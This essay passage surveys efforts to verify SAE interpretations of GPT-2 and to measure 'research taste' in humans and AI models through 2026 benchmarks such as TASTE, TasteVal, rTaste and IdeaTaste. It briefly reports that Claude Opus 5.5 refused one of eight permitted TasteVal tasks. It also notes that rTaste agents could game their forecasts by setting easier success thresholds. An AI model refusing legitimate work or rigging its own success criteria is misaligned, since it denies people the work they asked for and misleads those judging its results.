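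Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself. It changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the one-word replacements, so its internal computation must sometimes have changed too. To isolate the stand-in's own error, Ladner and Althoff proved an upper limit on how far its output could differ from that of the part it replaced, across a continuous region of activations around each sentence. They also searched the region for the largest error they could find. Both figures rose in GPT-2's later layers, so the poor results there can't be explained only by the proofs overestimating the error.

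Training the SAE for one layer of GPT-2 with verification in mind reduced the proven limit on its mismatch with the model by about 90%. But this did little to stabilise the interpretation. Only two or three of the 20 main features were certain to survive every change in the region.

The guarantees depend on a formal definition of "the same meaning", which in the first two sets of tests came from a dictionary of synonyms. Ladner and Althoff had a computer check their mathematical proofs in Lean, but Lean can't determine whether a synonym preserves the meaning of a particular sentence. For example, replacing "culture" with a synonym could easily change what a sentence means.

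They have also not verified a whole language model. They built each layer's region from sample activations instead of calculating everything that could reach that layer from the original sentences. To connect the layers, they would have to prove that all possible outputs of one layer fall within the region verified for the next. For the SAE they retrained, the verified region was still about five times too small.

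## Can research taste be learned and measured?

Researchers still have to choose which explanations are worth the effort, even though computers can check finished proofs and rerun experiments. Nanda and Olah use taste to make these choices, and both think, based on their experience, that beginners can acquire it. In 2026 several teams tried to measure taste, mostly to find out whether AI systems have it, and some of their tests also showed how much human experts agree about research ideas.

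### Learning from feedback

Nanda thinks taste is largely learned, although talent helps. He compares a beginner's intuition to an untrained neural network, which is inaccurate at first and improves with feedback from more decisions. How fast it improves depends on how soon that feedback arrives. A researcher can often find out within hours or days whether she correctly guessed which of two experiments would be more informative, but she may wait months to learn whether a problem was worth half a year of work. Nanda therefore expects people to become good at designing experiments long before they become good at choosing projects.

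In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah describes the same difficulty. Testing an idea properly takes so long that a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on her taste each year. His exercises provide faster but less reliable feedback instead. In one, she lists ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings she still disagrees with after thinking about them. In another, she watches for papers that try ideas she once had, and compares the results with what she expected. Someone who brainstorms regularly has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she pursues, so other people will test many of them for her. Olah also suggests that researchers ask how their own community's taste has been wrong in the past few years, because most people absorb their taste from those around them.

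Nanda also suggests that researchers predict a mentor's answer, and the reasons for it, before asking a question, so that they learn more from each conversation. Suppose a researcher expects her mentor to suggest testing the noun probe on more layers, but he asks whether the probe has just memorised a list of nouns. Comparing his answer with her prediction shows her a question she had not thought to ask. She then restates his argument in her own words and asks what she has missed.

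A researcher who learns to predict her mentor's judgements has learned good taste only if the mentor has it. Two of the people whose replies Olah reproduces doubted that researchers should rely on mentors' judgement. Christian Szegedy wrote that most of his errors came from listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began with ideas everyone called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students to ignore established researchers. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warned of survivorship bias, since people whose rejected ideas deserved rejection seldom get to give this advice. A researcher can avoid depending on a mentor's taste by watching other people try her ideas, because the feedback then comes from results.

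### When intuition deserves trust

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a paper on when to trust expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions quickly without comparing options. They agreed that intuition can be trusted only if the situation contains regular patterns that connect what the expert can see with what happens next, and the expert has had the chance to learn those patterns through practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not. They also concluded that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

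Small experimental choices come fairly close to meeting both conditions. The same kinds of bug and misleading correlation recur across projects, and the researcher usually learns soon whether she was right. Choosing a problem meets neither condition well, and the feedback is slow. If 60% of a researcher's choices turn out well, she needs about 194 of them to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% level, that she does better than chance. That would take nine months at five experiments a week, but 65 years at three projects a year.

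A researcher learns faster because a failed project teaches her more than the fact that it failed. Nanda recommends keeping a log and asking whether each outcome came from luck, execution or judgement. But a dozen projects are too few for the researcher or anyone else to tell whether she chooses projects well.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he was infecting them. Similarly, a supervisor who gives her favourite ideas to her best students, with the most computing time, may see those ideas succeed because of that support and credit her own judgement.

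Kahneman and Klein also noted that professionals often have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others. A researcher who is excellent at spotting bugs may therefore be no better than her colleagues at choosing a field. Nanda has seen something similar in the people he mentors, who generally develop strong convictions well before correct ones. He thinks conviction is still useful because it keeps people going through setbacks, and he thinks watching a few exciting ideas fail tends to correct it.

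### Do experienced researchers agree?

If experienced researchers have learned to recognise the same patterns, they should tend to prefer the same projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers judged each set of three, scoring every proposal from 1 to 5 and saying how confident they were. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

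The team then checked how often one researcher preferred the same proposal, out of two, as the two people in the other pair, who had not joined that discussion. Guessing would produce agreement 50% of the time.

| Judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
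| The 92 pairs selected for the final test | 77% |

The researchers agreed barely more often than chance before discussion, and discussion alone did not help. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only among judgements that a researcher still made with strong confidence afterwards. That figure comes from 65 comparisons, so its standard error is about 6 points even if the comparisons are independent. The increase from 59% could easily be noise, so it is unclear how much the discussions contributed.

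Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models from pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, using no proposal more than ten times. Many pairs combined proposals written for different questions, so often no other researcher had scored both. To measure agreement, the team therefore drew a score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. The result agreed with the first researcher's ranking for 77% of pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

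Both figures describe clear cases, chosen because someone saw a large difference. They do not show that researchers agree on three quarters of all proposals, which also include borderline cases.

The discussions help explain the low initial agreement. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the disagreements by cause. In 32% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, both people had found it confusing, or one did not know about earlier work. More care or reading could fix these. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how widely a technique would work, and experiments could eventually settle these. But 21% arose because the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success, which faster feedback would not change.

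### Agreement is not accuracy

Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE can't show whether the preferred ones were better. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each identify it with probability q. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% then corresponds to about 87% accuracy, and 53% to about 62%. So researchers who seem to agree only by chance could still have some skill.

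But if the researchers' mistakes are not independent, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. All ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and may have picked up similar preferences there. If two people always choose the proposal that uses a fashionable method, they will agree every time, however often the method fails.

Carrying out ideas can change how people judge them. *IdeaTaste* cites studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which AI-written ideas at first had an advantage over human ones, but the advantage narrowed once researchers carried the ideas out.

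Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. Scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, only narrowly beat chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Fable 5 scored 48% when set to reason briefly and 60% at its highest reasoning setting.

Part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers came from a failure to apply the instructions rather than from poor taste. The instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway when both proposals in a pair addressed the same question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals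 addressed the same one. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

### Taste as saved computing time

Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE scores models against experts' preferences, not against the results of running the experiments. Their own test, TasteVal, has eight problems from AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They keep the problems secret so that solutions don't end up in models' training data.

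An AI model or a human expert acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the results. The researcher then decides what to try next, until the experiments have used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed. This arrangement is meant to separate taste from programming skill. Opus 4.8 performed about as well doing both jobs as it did directing the coding agent.

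Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste as a saving in computing time:

multiplier = hours the expert needs to reach a score / hours the model needs to reach the same score

For each pair of runs, the model's multiplier is the time the expert takes to reach the weaker run's final score, divided by the time the model takes to reach it. If the expert's run is the weaker one and ends after 40 hours, and the model passes its final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 2.

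They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, and paid each to study the relevant literature first. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often varied widely between them. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight, but restricting the comparison to the other seven hardly changed its result.

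The comparison favoured the humans by setting the models' average over six runs against the best human attempt. But the experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, as many researchers now do. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, most of which was salary.

The study gives two very different rates of progress:

| Measure | Time to double |
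|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, 2023 to December 2025 | 14.0 months |
| Compute multiplier, since December 2025 | 3.0 months |
| Final score relative to the expert, whole period | 14.6 months |

These rates can differ because extra hours usually improve a score less and less. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40, and a model's score is always about 5% higher. The model reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its multiplier is 2, although its score after 40 hours is only 1.05. As models approach and pass the experts, a small lead in quality can look like a large saving in time. The three-month figure is relevant to forecasts of how quickly AI could speed up research, but it doesn't mean the models' solutions became twice as good every three months.

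The experts were still better at judging whether a result was significant. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest humans measured the spread between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, while the humans usually changed one thing at a time. These observations come from reading transcripts, without counts, and concern Fable 5.1 rather than the top-scoring Opus 5.5. The tasks were also designed for low scoring noise, which probably made the lack of repeats less harmful than it would be elsewhere.

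Making a model think for longer may encourage better habits. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 in a setup that made it keep reasoning between experiments. It often wrote down numerical predictions before experiments and listed what would make it stop one early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as in the standard setup, but the interval around that estimate ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the difference could be noise.

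In most research, nobody supplies a reliable score. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the tasks so that the researcher could not see the scoring rule or any scores. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts did not attempt these versions, so nobody knows whether their performance would have dropped as much. Both models made their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often chose public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

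### Choosing between one's own experiments

Whereas TasteVal tells the researcher what to improve, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let AI agents decide what to investigate and treated taste as the ability to judge which experiments are worth running before seeing the results. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, working once as a single researcher and once as a team. For each paper, they proposed five experiments that needed few resources, stated what result would count as success, estimated its probability, and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results.

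The auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in ways few researchers would have thought of. Most of the rest checked the paper or took an obvious next step.

The rankings were less impressive. The agents' first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked almost as well. The ranking's advantage over that rule was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. Agents tended to write down the most obvious experiment first and then rank it first. Comparing the rankings only with random choice would have made the agents look good at setting priorities.

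Kanke also scored the agents' probabilities by the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 from using the success rate on the other papers as the forecast. A new copy of the same model, shown only the paper and the five plans, did about equally well, so the agents' extra reading and searching had not measurably improved their forecasts.

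Models may predict results better when given a series of earlier ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given the earlier scores in the same run. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

The agents in Kanke's study set their own thresholds for success, so an agent could make its results more predictable by setting easier tests. A correct forecast is therefore not always a sign of good taste. In one case, four agents tested the same idea and all found evidence in its favour. Three had required a difference of 5 percentage points and succeeded, while the fourth had required 8 and failed.

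Kanke acknowledges that AI models supplied all the judgements and that no humans did the same task. Two of the three auditors were also models under study, and all three saw the results before judging an experiment's value. The auditors tended to rank successful experiments higher, so their rankings may reflect clear outcomes as well as good questions.

### Using the research community as the standard

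Other tests use what researchers do as the standard. In *IdeaTaste*, AI agents read the literature available up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals in four areas of computer science. The test measured how closely the proposals matched papers that human researchers published in those areas in 2026, and used the similarity among those papers as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level in their choice of literature and 18% in their ideas. They matched the human papers much more often on the problem than on the method.

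Even human papers rarely matched each other on method. In machine learning systems, one of the four areas, 28% of papers had a counterpart with the same problem but only 4% had one with the same approach. A low match rate for the agents' proposals could therefore mean that their ideas were original. To check this, 11 human reviewers judged 192 proposals and papers without being told who had written them. For expected success, the proposals averaged 50 out of 100 and the papers 71. Proposals with no human counterpart averaged 47, which is evidence against the agents having found good directions that people had overlooked.

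The reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, which may have influenced their scores. The comparison also favours the human papers because their authors had already tried the ideas and dropped many that failed. The six models did not include the strongest of the time.

*IdeaTaste* gives a clear reason not to treat a match with a human idea as a measure of quality. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched more human ideas than any other model tested, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. A model can match many papers by proposing what everyone is already likely to do.

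Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, which they measure by citations. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked that paper regardless of which one came first.

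Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 70% to 83%. A general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 82% without this training. The trained model also did well on later papers and at predicting which of two conference submissions had received better reviews. So it had learned something about what researchers value that was not limited to citation counts.

The second half of the study is less convincing. Tong and colleagues used a trained judge to reward another model for proposing promising ideas. Three AI judges chose that model's ideas over those it produced before this training 82% of the time. But when an untrained judge supplied the rewards, the figure was still 73%, so most of the improvement over the 50% expected by chance did not depend on the citation data. Nobody tested the proposed ideas, so the result may partly reflect biases in the AI judges.

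Trehan and Chopra object to citation-based tests in general because citations reflect an author's visibility and a journal's prestige more than the quality of the research. Tong and colleagues partly answer this by showing that their training still helped by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs of papers linked to the same academic and on pairs with closely matched topics. They accept that citations remain biased and that important papers may receive few at first. Two other tests use similar measures. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, and *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) combines seven measures from publication records into one index for six disciplines.

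A more basic problem with judging published abstracts is that they usually include the findings, whereas taste is most useful before anyone knows the result. Jaffe and Sherburn make this criticism of tests that rank completed papers, including the one by Tong and colleagues.

Trehan and Chopra asked eight models to choose between a next step that a paper's authors had recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. The models saw each of the 80 pairs in both orders, and chose the authors' suggestion both times for 45% to 67.5% of pairs. In a small pilot, people chose it 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so the figures aren't comparable. In 80% of pairs, the authors' suggestion shared more wording with the project description than the alternative did. A program that compared wording could therefore have scored 80%, higher than any of the models, without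 understanding the research. Trehan and Chopra present their results as a description of what models prefer, and do not treat the authors' choice as correct.

### Is it optimisation or taste?

The main doubt about TasteVal is that it may measure how well a model improves a score, while taste matters most when there is no score to improve. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* expects developers to train models to do well on tests of research taste with checkable answers, but is unsure whether the skill will carry over to problems whose answers are hard to check, which include much of AI safety. Trehan and Chopra similarly argue that automated discovery has worked mainly where someone has already chosen a measure of success, but that in most research someone must choose a direction before such a measure exists.

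Jaffe and Sherburn's own analysis supports part of this objection. They had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. Some used a known recipe with adjusted settings, some combined known methods, and a few changed a method in an important way. None introduced a component that did not already exist in the literature. Jaffe and Sherburn say that progress on their test has come from "shallow and moderate optimization" and may slow if further gains require new ideas.

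However, none of the human experts' solutions contained an invention either. Of those solutions, 72% combined known methods and 20% only adjusted a known recipe. The tasks may not have needed inventions, or 40 hours of computing may have been too little to develop one. In either case, TasteVal can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing things, because neither invented anything.

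The test requires more than mechanical tuning, so the objection goes too far if it means otherwise. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often did little more than try different settings on their first working solution, and o1 had a multiplier of just 0.07. To do better, a researcher had to choose informative experiments and learn from them, which is part of taste in Nanda's sense. TasteVal is good evidence that the best models can do this on small problems that have a clear score and were chosen by someone else.

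Si and colleagues compared human and AI-written ideas after researchers had carried them out, but none of the 2026 tests described here compared people and AI systems on the results of the directions they chose. Kanke proposes a study that could, in which each agent would divide a fixed research budget between its own experiments and could change its plans after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget. In *rTaste*, every experiment ran whatever its rank, so a bad ranking had no consequences for the agent. In Kanke's study, money spent on a poor experiment would be unavailable for a better one.
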